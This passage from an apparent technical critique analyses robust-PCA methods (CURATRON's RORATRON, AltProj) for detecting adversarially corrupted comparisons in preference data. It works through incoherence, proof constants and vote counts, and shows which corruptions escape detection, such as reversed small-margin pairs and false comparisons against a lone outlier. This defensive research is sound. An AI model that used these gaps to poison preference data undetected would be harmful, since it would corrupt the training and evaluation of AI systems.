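Ratings of responses to an actual prompt give realistic BTL parameters. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of 15 models' responses to a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. The ratings ranged from 0.20 to 0.95 and were spread fairly evenly, with the lowest furthest from the mean.

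| Centred scores | max s_i² / mean s_i² | μ² |
|---|---|---|
| Half the responses at +a, half at −a | 1 | 1 |
| Running example: 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Many responses spread evenly over [−1, 1] | 3 | about 2 |
| The 15 travel posts | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| One of 15 responses far from the rest, which are tied | 14 | 7.5 |
| One of n responses far from the rest, which are tied | n − 1 | n/2 |

The last row shows the largest value possible for a rank-two matrix. If m of the n responses (at most half) share one score and the rest share another, μ² is n/(2m). With 15 responses, one refusal among equally good answers gives 7.5, but three equally bad refusals give only 2.5.

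Gleich and Lim derived the same row lengths when they studied how many missing comparisons matrix completion can fill in. They concluded that their guarantee has little practical benefit unless the scores are nearly uniform. Missing entries and false ones cause similar difficulties, because comparisons between the other responses give a method that relies on low rank little information about an exceptional response.

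Nguyen and colleagues also give a formula for μ in the BTL case, but its leading factor is √(n/2), whereas their definition of incoherence gives √(1/2). The formula also divides by the smallest absolute centred score, so it is infinite if any response has exactly the average score, as response 3 does in the running example. The formula is a valid upper bound, but it isn't useful because it is always at least √n, while the smallest valid μ is at most √(n/2).

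For general rank-two preferences with log-odds u_i v_j − v_i u_j, where u and v are orthogonal, the squared length of row i is u_i²/‖u‖² + v_i²/‖v‖². A response with an unremarkable position in the ranking can therefore raise μ because its comparisons are unusually decisive.

### Why a lone outlier resembles corruption

A response that is much better or worse than all the others produces large log-odds in its own row. It produces only one unusually large entry in every other row, just as a single corrupted comparison would. The uncorrupted matrix then looks like a sparse matrix of errors.

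Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. Suppose four competent responses have scores of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, and a blank fifth response scores −5. After centring, μ² is 2.48, just below the maximum of 2.5 for five responses. If an adversary reverses the first response's comparison with the blank one, the log-odds change from 5.3 to −5.3.

This is a larger change than the reversal of response 1 against response 5 in the running example, but it raises the second pair of singular values only to 0.52, whereas the reversal raised it from 0 to 3.08. A rank-two matrix that contains the false value and sets the four good responses exactly equal is wrong by at most 0.6 in any entry. With ten votes per pair, the standard error of the log-odds between two similar responses is also about 0.6, so sampling noise could easily account for the difference.

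The false entry is still identifiable under the BTL model. The first response leads the second by 0.2 and the second leads the blank one by 5.1, so the first should lead the blank one by 5.3. Comparisons through the other two good responses give the same value.

A developer could also remove an obviously blank response before splitting the matrix. That would lower μ² from 2.48 to 1.4 in this example, but the four remaining responses would be too few to guarantee unique scores if each can have even one corrupted comparison.

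## How robust PCA computes the split

Any matrix L splits the observed log-odds matrix M if S is set to M − L, so an algorithm has to find the split in which L has low rank and S is sparse. Convex methods replace rank and sparsity with sums that a solver can minimise exactly. Alternating methods fit a low-rank matrix, move the entries that fit worst into S, and repeat. Both rely on honest comparisons constraining one another.

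### Locating the error by hand

In the running example, the adversary changed response 1's log-odds against response 5 from 4 to −4, but the two-step sums through responses 2, 3 and 4 all still give 4. So do the twelve longer routes, such as 3 − 2 + 3 through response 4 and then response 2. If −4 were correct, all fifteen indirect routes would have to contain an error. That would take at least three false comparisons, because the three two-step routes have no comparison in common, but the data can be explained by just one false comparison, the direct one.

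Adding log-odds along a route assumes that every response has a score. Robust PCA assumes only rank two, which gives a weaker relation. A skew-symmetric matrix has rank at most two exactly when every four responses a, b, c and d satisfy

M_ab M_cd − M_ac M_bd + M_ad M_bc = 0.

For responses 1, 2, 3 and 5, this becomes 1 × 2 − 2 × 3 + M_15 × 1 = 0, so M_15 must be 4. The equations for responses 1, 2, 4, 5 and for 1, 3, 4, 5 also give 4. The observed −4 violates all three, while the two equations that leave out response 1 or response 5 still hold. Only the comparison between responses 1 and 5 appears in all three violated equations.

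If responses 2, 3 and 4 were exactly tied, M_15 would be multiplied by zero in each equation and could take any value. The rank-two constraint therefore gives no protection against corruption when one response is far from a tied group.

The number of spare equations depends on how many free values the model has. BTL log-odds have n − 1, and a formula in *GL-LowPopArt* (2025) gives 2n − 3 for skew-symmetric matrices of rank two.

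| Responses | Comparisons | Spare under rank two | Spare under BTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 15 | 105 | 78 | 91 |

With four responses, the single spare equation can show that there is an error but not which comparison is wrong, because changing almost any one of the six comparisons could make the equation hold again.

### The convex programme

The ideal split would combine the lowest possible rank with the fewest corrupted entries. Finding it is NP-hard in general, as Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, point out, so no known method is fast for every large matrix. The usual substitute is to

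minimise ‖L‖_* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M.

The nuclear norm ‖L‖_* is the sum of L's singular values, and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of S's entries. Minimising the nuclear norm tends to push small singular values to exactly zero, which lowers the rank, since rank is the number of non-zero singular values. Minimising ‖S‖₁ tends to do the same to small entries of S. Both norms are convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and standard solvers can find the solution.

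The weight λ determines which part an entry goes into. A matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 adds 1 to the objective if it goes into L and λ if it goes into S. An n × n matrix of ones adds n in L and λn² in S. The single entry goes into S and the full matrix into L when λ is between 1/n and 1. The standard choice, 1/√n, is the geometric mean of these limits. It is also roughly the value at which a matrix of random signs adds the same amount in either part. Wright, Ganesh and colleagues (2009) derived this scaling in *Robust Principal Component Analysis* from the conditions for an optimal solution.

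Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, proved that the programme with λ = 1/√n recovers both parts of an n × n matrix exactly, with probability at least 1 − c/n¹⁰, under these conditions:

- The rank of L is at most a constant times n / (μ²(log n)²).
- At most a constant fraction of all n² entries are corrupted.
- The positions of the corrupted entries are uniformly random.

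The corrupted entries can have any size and sign. The theorem does not specify its constants. Its definition of incoherence, which writes μ for the μ² used here, has an extra condition on the largest entry of UVᵀ. For BTL data, UVᵀ is the log-odds matrix divided by its singular value, and in the running example the extra condition raises the required μ² from 1.5 to 4. Candès and colleagues also showed that if the programme succeeds, it still succeeds when some of the corrupted entries return to their true values.

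The theorem's assumption that corrupted entries fall at random positions describes an adversary poorly, since an adversary might attack only the comparisons of the best response. Even when the attacked pairs are random, preference data doesn't strictly fit the theorem, because corrupted entries come in mirrored pairs and never fall on the diagonal. Wright and colleagues, who proved a similar theorem, warn that the strong performance it describes appears only in sufficiently large matrices.

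The running example is too small for any λ to make the programme return the true split. The objective is 14.1 + 16λ for the true split. Leaving everything in L gives 18.9, which is lower if λ is above 0.30. Putting everything in S gives 40λ, which is lower if λ is below 0.59. Every λ meets at least one of these conditions.

### Guarantees for any pattern of corruption

Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave the first guarantee that doesn't assume random positions. Candès and colleagues restate one consequence as a limit on d, the largest number of corrupted comparisons for any response:

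d √(μ²r/n) < 1/12.

The permitted number of corrupted comparisons per response grows only with the square root of n, so the permitted fraction of each row shrinks as the matrix grows. If scores are spread evenly over a range, μ² is about 2. With r = 2, the condition then allows one corrupted comparison per response only if there are more than 576 responses.

Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2010), in *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers*, raised the limit to a constant fraction of each row. For square matrices, a simplified version of their conditions holds whenever

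d ≤ n / (15μ²r).

With 60 evenly spaced scores, this allows one corrupted comparison per response, or up to 30 corrupted pairs in total, wherever the adversary places them. That limit is lower than the one in the theorem for random positions by roughly a factor of the rank, which is only two here. Their theorem also covers data with small errors in every entry.

With 60 evenly spaced scores and one corrupted comparison per response, the guarantee's full conditions allow at least every λ from 0.12 to 0.61. This range includes the standard λ of 1/√n, which is 0.13 here. But Netrapalli and colleagues found in their experiments that 1/√n did not give exact recovery when incoherence was large, and they used μ/√n instead.

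### AltProj line by line

RORATRON uses AltProj, an algorithm by Netrapalli and colleagues that works with rank and sparsity directly. Its inputs are the matrix M, the target rank r, the desired accuracy ε and a parameter β that scales the thresholds.

1. Calculate the largest singular value of M and multiply it by β to get the initial threshold. Copy every entry of M at least that large in absolute value into S, and set the rest of S to zero. This operation is called hard thresholding, and it keeps the full value of each entry that it selects.
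2. Start stage k = 1.
3. Calculate the singular values σ_k and σ_{k+1} of M − S and set the new threshold to β(σ_{k+1} + (1/2)^t σ_k), where t is the number of passes already completed in this stage.
4. Use ordinary PCA to find L, the best rank-k approximation to M − S.
5. Calculate the residual M − L and apply the new threshold to it. The entries that reach the threshold form the new S. Because this step rebuilds S from nothing, an honest entry that an earlier pass flagged can return to L.
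6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a number of passes proportional to log(1/ε). The threshold shrinks towards βσ_{k+1}, so later passes can find smaller corruptions.
7. Stop if the part of M − S beyond rank k is negligible. Otherwise keep S, increase k by one and return to step 3, up to k = r.

Step 7 of the published pseudocode mistakenly tests the (k + 1)th singular value of L. This value is always zero because L has rank k, so a literal implementation would stop after the first stage. The accompanying comment refers to the "remaining part", so the test was presumably meant for M − S.

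Adding one rank per stage helps when the singular values differ greatly. After the initial threshold, the remaining corruptions can be nearly as large as the top singular value and would obscure the patterns associated with smaller singular values. AltProj therefore estimates those patterns only after earlier stages have removed most of the corruption.

A pass in stage k takes O(kn²) operations, so r stages take O(n²r² log(1/ε)) in total. The best bound that Netrapalli and colleagues cite for convex solvers is O(n³/ε). The difference matters for video, where a matrix can have thousands of columns, but either method is fast enough for 15 responses.

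### The noiseless theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that L has rank at most r, that d ≤ n/(512μ²r) and that β = 4μ²r/n. If M is exactly L + S, AltProj then returns estimates with three properties:

- The square root of the summed squared errors in L is at most ε.
- Every entry of S is within ε/n of its true value.
- Every non-zero entry in the estimate of S is truly corrupted.

The last one, the support property, means that a developer could discard the flagged comparisons or collect them again without losing any uncorrupted data. AltProj may not flag every corrupted comparison, because it can miss corruptions smaller than its final threshold. In the noiseless case, the missed corruptions are at most ε/n in size, so they are harmless. A second theorem allows limited sampling noise, in which case the missed corruptions can be larger.

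The proof follows the error E that remains in M − S after each pass.

1. If every row and column of E has at most d non-zero entries, none larger than e, then no singular value of E exceeds de. With a small d, E changes the main singular vectors of L only slightly.
2. Incoherence spreads the resulting error in the low-rank fit thinly over all the entries. Standard results limit only the total error, so Netrapalli and colleagues expand each singular vector as a series in powers of E. The terms correspond to walks along corrupted comparisons, and they shrink quickly when each response has few of them.
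3. The error in every entry of L is then below the threshold. Honest entries stay out of S, and any corruption left in M − S is small.
4. The next pass starts with a smaller E. The part of the error bound that depends on σ_k halves each time, but the part that depends on σ_{k+1} remains until the next stage.

The argument fails for the running example at the start because the corruption's singular value, 8, is larger than the true matrix's, 7.07, so an unthresholded fit follows the corruption. The table shows the residuals, observed minus fitted, for two rank-two fits. One uses every observed entry, and the other uses the matrix after moving −4 into S and putting a zero in its place.

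| Comparison | Observed log-odds | Residual, using all entries | Residual, after moving −4 into S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 5 | −4 | −0.3 | −4.9 |
| 2 against 4 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| 1 against 2, 4 against 5 | 1 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1 against 4, 2 against 5 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 against 3, 3 against 4 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1 against 3, 3 against 5 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

In the fit to all entries, the false comparison has one of the smallest residuals, and a threshold would flag the comparison of response 2 against response 4 first. With −4 in S, the false comparison stands out. An initial threshold of 3.5 and later thresholds of 1 would flag only that comparison. The fitted log-odds of response 1 against response 5 would then rise from 0.9 to 1.5, 2.0 and 2.4 over the next three passes and eventually converge to the true value of 4.

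AltProj's own formulas don't produce these thresholds. The β in the theorem gives an initial threshold of 15.3. This and all later thresholds are above every residual, so AltProj would flag nothing. In practice, Netrapalli and colleagues used smaller thresholds and suggested β = 1/√n. That gives an initial threshold of 2.8, which flags three comparisons, two of them honest. The support property holds only for the β in the theorem, so a flag doesn't prove corruption under the practical setting.

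### Paired singular values

Raising the rank by one at each stage doesn't suit preference matrices. *A skew-symmetric Lanczos bidiagonalization method for computing several largest eigenpairs* (Huang and Jia, 2022) shows why the non-zero singular values of a skew-symmetric matrix come in pairs. If a singular value σ has left vector u and right vector v, it also has left vector v and right vector −u. The best rank-one approximation could therefore use either pair of vectors or any rotation between them.

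Each term of the honest BTL matrix s1ᵀ − 1sᵀ is a best rank-one approximation of the matrix. In the running example, the true log-odds of response 1 against response 2 are 1, but s1ᵀ gives 2 and −1sᵀ gives −1. Which one the software returns depends on rounding errors or its starting point. Neither term is skew-symmetric, so a threshold applied to the residual could flag response 1 against response 2 but not the same comparison in reverse.

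AltProj's theorem still holds because it doesn't require a unique approximation. But its error bound for stage one is proportional to σ_2, which equals σ_1 here, so the bound guarantees almost no progress in that stage.

The simple fix is to start at k = 2 and estimate both dimensions together. The fit is then unique unless the second and third singular values are equal. It is also skew-symmetric, and hard thresholding preserves this symmetry because mirrored entries have the same absolute value. Gleich and Lim used this property to fill in missing comparisons with an existing solver, without adding a skew-symmetry constraint.

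### Solvers from 2025 and 2026

*Robust Principal Component Analysis via ℓ0 Alternating Minimization* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits all the dimensions together from the start. It minimises half the squared residual plus a penalty for each non-zero entry of S, with a fixed limit on the rank of L. Like AltProj, it alternates between a low-rank fit and hard thresholding, and it gradually lowers the penalty. Lyu and colleagues note that a fit is not unique if the last singular value it keeps equals the first one it drops, and they show that such a tie has probability zero for random matrices. However, the tie always occurs for full-rank skew-symmetric matrices when the rank limit is odd, so the limit for preference data should be even.

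On random square matrices with 500 to 2,500 rows, the new method needed 89 to 106 iterations, while AltProj needed about 2,050. Both identified the corrupted entries almost perfectly. This speed is of little use for small preference matrices, and starting with a low-rank fit to the raw data is a disadvantage. In the running example, it would lead the method to flag the comparison of response 2 against response 4 before the reversed comparison. The result also depends on the initial penalty. At a tenth of the default value, the method classified nearly every entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix as corrupted.

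Other recent work covers matrices of unknown rank. *Robust principal component analysis with rank and cardinality regularization under matrix factorization* (Li, Bian and Toh, 2026) penalises the rank itself instead of fixing it. *Transformed ℓ1 Regularizations for Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2025) replaces the nuclear norm because that norm tended to overestimate the rank in earlier experiments. Neither method is necessary for BTL data, because its rank is known to be two.

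Setting the rank too high can cause L to absorb the corruptions. In *Certifying optimality in nonconvex robust PCA*, Gong, Lai and Ma (2026) studied methods that write L as a product of two thin matrices and minimise the sum of the absolute residuals. They proved that, for randomly placed corruptions and a sufficiently large matrix, the true L is a local minimum if the product has the correct rank. If the permitted rank is higher, small changes to the true L can reduce the sum by fitting the corruptions. In the running example, the corrupted matrix has rank four, so a rank-four fit would reproduce it exactly and leave nothing in S.

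Even with the correct rank, Gong and colleagues show that the global minimum can be wrong. This happens in the running example. Counting each pair once, the true matrix differs from the observed one by a total of 8, all of it in one comparison. Another rank-two matrix differs by only 7. It keeps the false −4 and changes three honest comparisons:

| Comparison | Observed log-odds | True matrix | Closer rank-two matrix |
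|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 5 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 against 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 against 5 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 against 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Counting the changed comparisons would favour the true matrix, which has one change against three. Minimising that count is too slow for large matrices, but a developer with only a few responses could search exhaustively. With 15 responses, there are about 193,000 ways to mark at most three of the 105 comparisons as corrupted, and a computer could check whether the remaining comparisons fit a rank-two matrix in each case. With real votes, the check would need a tolerance for sampling noise.

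## The ranking guarantee and what its constants permit

With finitely many votes, the observed log-odds contain sampling noise as well as corruption, so no algorithm can recover the true matrix exactly. Theorem 1 of the CURATRON paper therefore bounds the ranking error. If the corruption is sparse enough and there are enough votes, RORATRON's ranking error is at most ε with high probability. The argument holds for BTL data once a few minor errors are corrected, but its constants are very large. With evenly spread scores, the theorem covers one corrupted comparison per response only when there are about 2,000 responses, and it then requires more than 10¹⁸ votes per pair.

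### What the theorem requires at each step

RORATRON takes as input the votes and the rank r of the honest log-odds matrix (r = 2 for BTL data). Almost every step adds a condition.

| Step | Operation | Condition in Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimate P_ij as the vote share of i over j, set P_ji to one minus that share, and put 1/2 on the diagonal | At least K independent votes for every pair |
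| 2 | Apply the link function to every entry | The true matrix has rank at most r after this step |
| 3 | Split the result into L and S by robust PCA | L is μ-incoherent, and d < n/(512μ²r) |
| 4 | Transform L back into probabilities | None |
| 5 | Rank by Copeland's method | None, but the method's worst-case factor γ enters K |

Step 3 looks for the L and S whose sum is closest to the observed matrix, where L has rank at most r and S has at most d non-zero entries in any row or column. Nguyen and colleagues use AltProj for this. They note that any other robust PCA method could replace it, but the theorem's constants come from the analysis of AltProj.

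The required K also depends on two properties of the true preferences:

- Δ is the smallest absolute log-odds between any two responses. Under the BTL model, it is the smallest gap between two scores.
- B is the steepest slope of the link function between P_min/2 and 1 − P_min/2, where P_min is the smallest entry of P. For the logit, B is 1/(p(1 − p)) at p = P_min/2. (The CURATRON paper calls this constant L.)

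Let N be the matrix of sampling noise in the log-odds. The theorem gives two formulas for K, with natural logarithms:

K ≥ 16,384 μ⁴(1 + γ)B²(log n)²(10 log n + 2 log 2) / (εΔ²)

K ≥ 8,192 μ⁴(1 + γ)B²n²(5 log n + log 2) / (εΔ²).

The first formula applies if the largest singular value of N is at most 2 log n times its largest entry. The second requires only that it be at most n times the largest entry, which is true of every n × n matrix. (The theorem misprints this second condition, but the lemma in its proof states it correctly.) For independent noise, the ratio of the largest singular value to the largest entry grows roughly as √(n/log n). The first formula is therefore reasonable for small matrices, but its assumption starts to fail somewhere above a thousand responses.

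If all the conditions hold, the ranking error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − 1/n³. Corollary 1 applies this to the BTL model, where r = 2 and the corruption limit becomes n/(1024μ²).

### From noisy votes to wrongly ordered pairs

The proof follows the sampling noise through the algorithm.

1. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's, bounds the probability that a vote share from K votes is far from the true one. An error in the share can grow by a factor of at most B when it becomes an error in log-odds. Adding the probabilities for all n² entries shows that, for large enough K, the largest singular value of N is below a chosen level τ with probability at least 1 − 1/n³.
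2. The noisy-case theorem of Netrapalli and colleagues then limits the error in L. It requires every entry of N to be at most σ_r/(100n), where σ_r is the smallest non-zero singular value of the true L. The square root of the summed squared errors in L is then at most

 ε′ + 2μ²r(7‖N‖₂ + (8n/√r)‖N‖_∞),

 where ‖N‖₂ is the largest singular value of N, ‖N‖_∞ is its largest absolute entry, and ε′ is the accuracy at which AltProj stops.
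3. Nguyen and colleagues simplify this bound to ε′ + 32μ²n‖N‖₂. They choose ε′ and τ so that the total is at most ½nΔ√(ε/(1 + γ)).
4. Every true log-odds value is at least Δ away from zero. To give a pair the wrong favourite, L must therefore be wrong by at least Δ in that entry, which adds at least Δ² to the summed squared errors. Dividing the total by Δ² shows that L has the wrong favourite in at most a fraction ε/(1 + γ) of all pairs.
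5. Copeland ranking multiplies this fraction by at most 1 + γ, so the final ranking error is at most ε.

In step 2, the CURATRON paper miscopies 8n/√r as 8n/r, which makes the bound too small. The bound of 32μ²n‖N‖₂ still holds in the BTL case, where r = 2, because the correct expression is below it for three or more responses. Ranks of four and above would need a constant larger than 32.

Step 5 includes the factor γ because Copeland ranking doesn't always find the ranking that best fits a table. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, proved that sorting by wins contradicts at most five times as many pairs as the best ranking. They also constructed tables where the ratio gets arbitrarily close to five, so γ = 5 can't be improved in general.

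Suppose the repaired table has the wrong favourite in a fraction q of the pairs. The true ranking contradicts the table in exactly those pairs, so the best-fitting ranking contradicts it in at most a fraction q, and Copeland ranking in at most 5q. Copeland ranking can also be wrong where it agrees with the table, but only in pairs where the table is wrong, which adds at most q. It therefore gets at most a fraction 6q of the pairs wrong. If the table is transitive, Copeland ranking fits it perfectly and gets at most q wrong.

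This reasoning requires a true ranking, so the preferences must be transitive. Theorem 1 omits this condition. If three responses form a cycle, as rank-two preferences allow, any ranking of them gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, so the error is at least one third regardless of the number of votes. Corollary 1 avoids the problem because BTL preferences are always transitive.

### How many corrupted comparisons the limit allows

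For BTL data, d must be below n/(1024μ²), and μ² is at least 1, so the theorem allows no corruption with 1,024 responses or fewer. The table shows roughly how many responses are needed for the theorem to cover one corrupted comparison per response, with μ² computed directly as ½(1 + max s_i²/mean s_i²) for centred scores.

| Centred scores | μ² | Responses needed for d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half at +a, half at −a | 1 | 1,024 |
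| Spread evenly over a range | about 2 | 2,048 |
| Spread like the ratings of the 15 travel posts | 2.1 | 2,150 |
| Drawn from a normal distribution | about 8.5 | 9,000 |
| One response far from the rest, which are tied | n/2 | no number is enough |

The normal distribution does badly because its extremes move further from the mean as the sample grows, so μ² keeps rising. Nguyen and colleagues use 15 and 500 responses in their experiments, both outside the theorem's range whatever the scores are.

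The first row of the table is also of limited use, because the smallest μ² requires exact ties within each half, and a tie makes Δ zero and the required K infinite. The infinite K is an artefact of the proof, since a ranking can't put a tied pair in the wrong order.

### The extra factor in the incoherence formula

The CURATRON paper's own formula for μ would rule out even these cases. For log-odds of the form uvᵀ − vuᵀ, with u and v orthogonal, its Lemma 2 gives

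μ = √(n/2) × √(u_max²/u_min² + v_max²/v_min²),

where the subscripts refer to the largest and smallest absolute entries. (The printed version has v_max in both places in the last fraction.) Each ratio is at least 1, so μ² is at least n, and the corruption limit n/(1024μ²) is at most 1/1024. Corollary 1 refers to this lemma for the value of μ. Read literally, it allows no corrupted comparisons for any number of responses.

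As noted earlier, the factor should be √(1/2). In the squared row length u_i²/‖u‖² + v_i²/‖v‖², ‖u‖² is at least n times u_min², and likewise for v, so the squared length is at most

(1/n)(u_max²/u_min² + v_max²/v_min²).

The definition of incoherence allows a squared length of up to 2μ²/n. The two factors of 1/n cancel, so half the sum of the ratios is always large enough for μ². The printed formula is too large by a factor of exactly √n, presumably because someone changed the normalisation of the singular vectors in one place but not the other. The workshop version of the paper, which Nguyen and colleagues published in June 2024, contains the same extra factor.

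Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lemma to Rajkumar and Agarwal's *When can we rank well from comparisons...?*, whose guarantee for O(n log n) pairs is another reason to reject the extra factor. The guarantee relies on matrix completion, which needs more entries as incoherence rises. If μ² were always at least n under the definition used here, standard matrix completion guarantees would require more entries than the matrix has.

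The CURATRON abstract claims that the algorithm tolerates O(n) corrupted comparisons per response. With the corrected formula, this holds if μ² stays bounded as n grows, as it does for evenly spread scores. The allowed number then rises in proportion to n but never exceeds about 0.1% of a response's comparisons. For normally distributed scores, μ² grows in proportion to log n, so the allowed number grows only as n/log n. For a lone outlier among tied responses, the allowed number stays at zero.

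### How well Copeland ranking does without any cleaning

Such a small amount of corruption can hardly damage a ranking in the first place. If each of n responses has at most d corrupted comparisons, the adversary has altered at most nd/2 pairs, or a fraction d/(n − 1) of the total. Under the theorem's limit, this fraction is below 0.1%. With 2,048 evenly spread scores and d = 1, the adversary has altered at most 1,024 of about 2.1 million pairs.

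Suppose a developer skips robust PCA and applies Copeland ranking directly to the corrupted table, with enough votes to make sampling noise negligible. The factor of six from the proof still applies, so the ranking error is at most about 0.6%, or 0.3% if μ² = 2. For any target ε above 0.6%, cleaning the matrix does not improve the ranking guarantee.

Counting wins directly gives a more concrete limit. When the true scores are all different, the number of wins without corruption drops by one with each place in the ranking. Corruption changes any response's number of wins by at most d, so two responses can swap places or tie only if they are at most 2d places apart in the true ranking. With d = 1, the response that Copeland ranking puts first must be one of the true top three. When training on the best of 2,048 responses, using the second or third best instead makes a negligible difference.

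Nguyen and colleagues motivate their method with a claim that seems to contradict this. Their Claim 1 states that ranking the corrupted table directly can give an error of O(1), which they present as evidence of how bad the ranking can be. But O(1) only means that some constant bounds the error, and every fraction is at most 1. Their example of a large error reverses every comparison in the table, which would require d = n − 1. For an adversary who respects the limit, their proof gives an altered fraction of at most

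d(2n − 1 − d) / (n(n − 1)),

which is about 2d/n, or less than 0.2%. Even this is twice the true maximum, because it counts d responses as having all of their comparisons corrupted.

Where the theorem applies, the advantage of robust PCA over Copeland ranking is that it recovers the log-odds and identifies the false entries. A developer who keeps only pairs with a large margin needs accurate log-odds. A developer who knows which comparisons are false can also look for the annotators responsible.

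### The votes that AltProj's noise condition requires

For BTL data with centred scores, both non-zero singular values of L are n times the root-mean-square score. AltProj's noisy-case theorem requires the noise in every entry to be at most σ_r/(100n). This noise limit is therefore one hundredth of the root-mean-square score, regardless of the number of responses.

If the scores are spread evenly over [−1, 1], their root mean square is 0.58 and the noise limit is 0.0058. The standard error of the log-odds between two similar responses is 2/√K, so K must be about 120,000 just to bring this error down to the limit. The scores of the 15 travel posts are closer together, with a root mean square of 0.22, so K must be about 810,000. Keeping all 105 of their comparisons within the limit with 95% probability would take roughly ten million votes per pair.

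Even then, AltProj's error bound is fairly loose. For r = 2 and μ² = 2, the typical error it permits in an entry of L is about 45 times the largest noise in any entry. In practice, a rank-two fit to honest data should reduce the noise, because each response's score draws on all of its comparisons. The bound must cover noise that an adversary arranges as unfavourably as possible, whereas sampling noise is random. Netrapalli and colleagues list better results for random noise as an open problem.

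AltProj's noisy-case theorem still guarantees that every flagged entry is truly corrupted, but the largest corruption that can go unflagged is also about 45 times the largest noise. With scores spread over [−1, 1] and noise at the limit, that is 0.26. Reversing a comparison changes its log-odds by twice the lead, so an adversary could escape detection only by reversing pairs with a lead of 0.13 or less, which is about one pair in eight if the scores are evenly spread. Nguyen and colleagues infer from the theorem that RORATRON identifies the corrupted comparisons, but the theorem guarantees this only for the larger corruptions.

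### The votes that Theorem 1 requires

Theorem 1 requires far more votes than AltProj needs. The table evaluates both formulas at ε = 0.1 and γ = 5 for three cases: the running example with scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the travel posts, and 2,048 scores spread evenly over [−1, 1]. Only the last case has enough responses for the theorem to allow any corruption.

| Scores | n | μ² | B | Δ | K, first formula | K, second formula |
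|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 5 | 1.5 | 112 | 1 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 3.0 × 10¹² |
| Travel posts | 15 | 2.10 | 7.43 | 0.05 | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Evenly spread | 2,048 | 2.00 | 17.8 | 0.00098 | 5.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10²³ |

The highest and lowest ratings of the 15 travel blog posts differ by 0.75, so P_min is 0.32, and the slope of the logit at half that value gives B = 7.43. The smallest gap between two ratings is 0.05. Even with the first formula, ranking the posts would take 2.1 × 10¹⁵ votes in total, or about 260,000 from every person on Earth. The workshop version has a different formula for K, which gives 7.5 × 10¹³ votes per pair for the same posts. That formula contains μ², but the workshop version's proof leads to μ⁴.

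Most of the excess comes from how the proof converts an error in L into wrongly ordered pairs. The proof allows for AltProj multiplying the noise by a large factor, then requires the resulting error to be small compared with Δ, as if every pair were as close as the closest one. For the travel posts, the noise in every entry must stay below 0.0000044, although the smallest true log-odds are 0.05. This limit is 500 times stricter than AltProj's own noise condition, and because noise falls with the square root of K, meeting it takes 250,000 times as many votes.

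A much simpler argument gives a better result for the same posts. With only 15 responses, the theorem requires d = 0, so it covers only honest votes. In that case, a developer could take the majority in each pair. The closest pairs have a win rate of 0.5125, so by Hoeffding's inequality, about 41,000 votes per pair are enough to get all 105 majorities right with probability at least 1 − 1/n³, as in Theorem 1. Copeland ranking would then be perfect, whereas the theorem needs about 500 million times as many votes to guarantee an error of at most 10%.

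Nguyen and colleagues summarise the first formula's requirement as O(n² poly log n) votes in total, meaning n² times some power of log n. This treats B and Δ as constants, but they can't both stay constant as n grows if the scores are all different. If the scores share a fixed range, the smallest gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, so K grows at least as fast as n². If the smallest gap stays fixed, the range grows with n, so P_min shrinks exponentially and B grows exponentially. Niranjan and Rajkumar list the best known requirement for uncorrupted BTL data as order log n votes per pair, also omitting factors that depend on the scores.

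### Why the method may work outside the proven range

The conditions of Theorem 1 are sufficient for RORATRON to succeed, but they may not be necessary. Several results suggest that the true limits are far less strict.

Hsu, Kakade and Zhang proved a guarantee for the convex programme. Its corruption limit for BTL data is n/(30μ²), about 34 times higher than AltProj's. Both methods solve the same problem, so the 512 in AltProj's condition doesn't mark the point where the low-rank and sparse parts become impossible to separate.

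Nguyen and colleagues call the assumption "information-theoretically tight", but Netrapalli and colleagues claim only that their limit is tight up to constants. Their example is a matrix with r square blocks of ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An adversary who changes a fraction 1/r of the entries in some rows can erase a block, leaving no evidence of it in the remaining data. The example proves that the allowed fraction must shrink in proportion to 1/r. For r = 2, however, erasing a block requires changing half of the entries in each affected row, while the theorem allows fewer than one in a thousand.

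Preference data have a similar ceiling at n/4 corrupted comparisons per response, where two different sets of scores can fit the same table. An adversary can achieve this by applying the earlier construction to two equal groups of tied responses, which gives both explanations the lowest possible incoherence, μ² = 1, and n/4 corrupted comparisons per response. If the limit has the form c × n/μ², the largest workable c for rank-two data therefore lies between 1/30, from the convex guarantee, and 1/4. The constant in AltProj's theorem is 1/1024.

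Netrapalli and colleagues also reported that AltProj exactly recovered random rank-5 matrices with up to 40% of the entries corrupted, about a thousand times the fraction their theorem allows at that rank. However, they placed the corruptions at random, used smaller thresholds than the theorem prescribes and added no sampling noise, so their tests don't show how AltProj would perform under a deliberate attack on a small set of noisy votes.

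The dependence on μ, by contrast, is partly unavoidable, because a method that relies only on the matrix's low rank cannot detect a false comparison between a lone outlier and one of a group of tied responses.

For 15 responses with scores like those of the travel posts, neither AltProj's theorem nor the convex guarantee covers even one corrupted comparison. But with exact probabilities and the full BTL model, if at most three comparisons per response are corrupted, only the true scores fit the matrix within that limit, and taking the median of the two-step sums recovers them. The theorems don't establish how much of this corruption robust PCA can handle.

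## Single votes and missing comparisons

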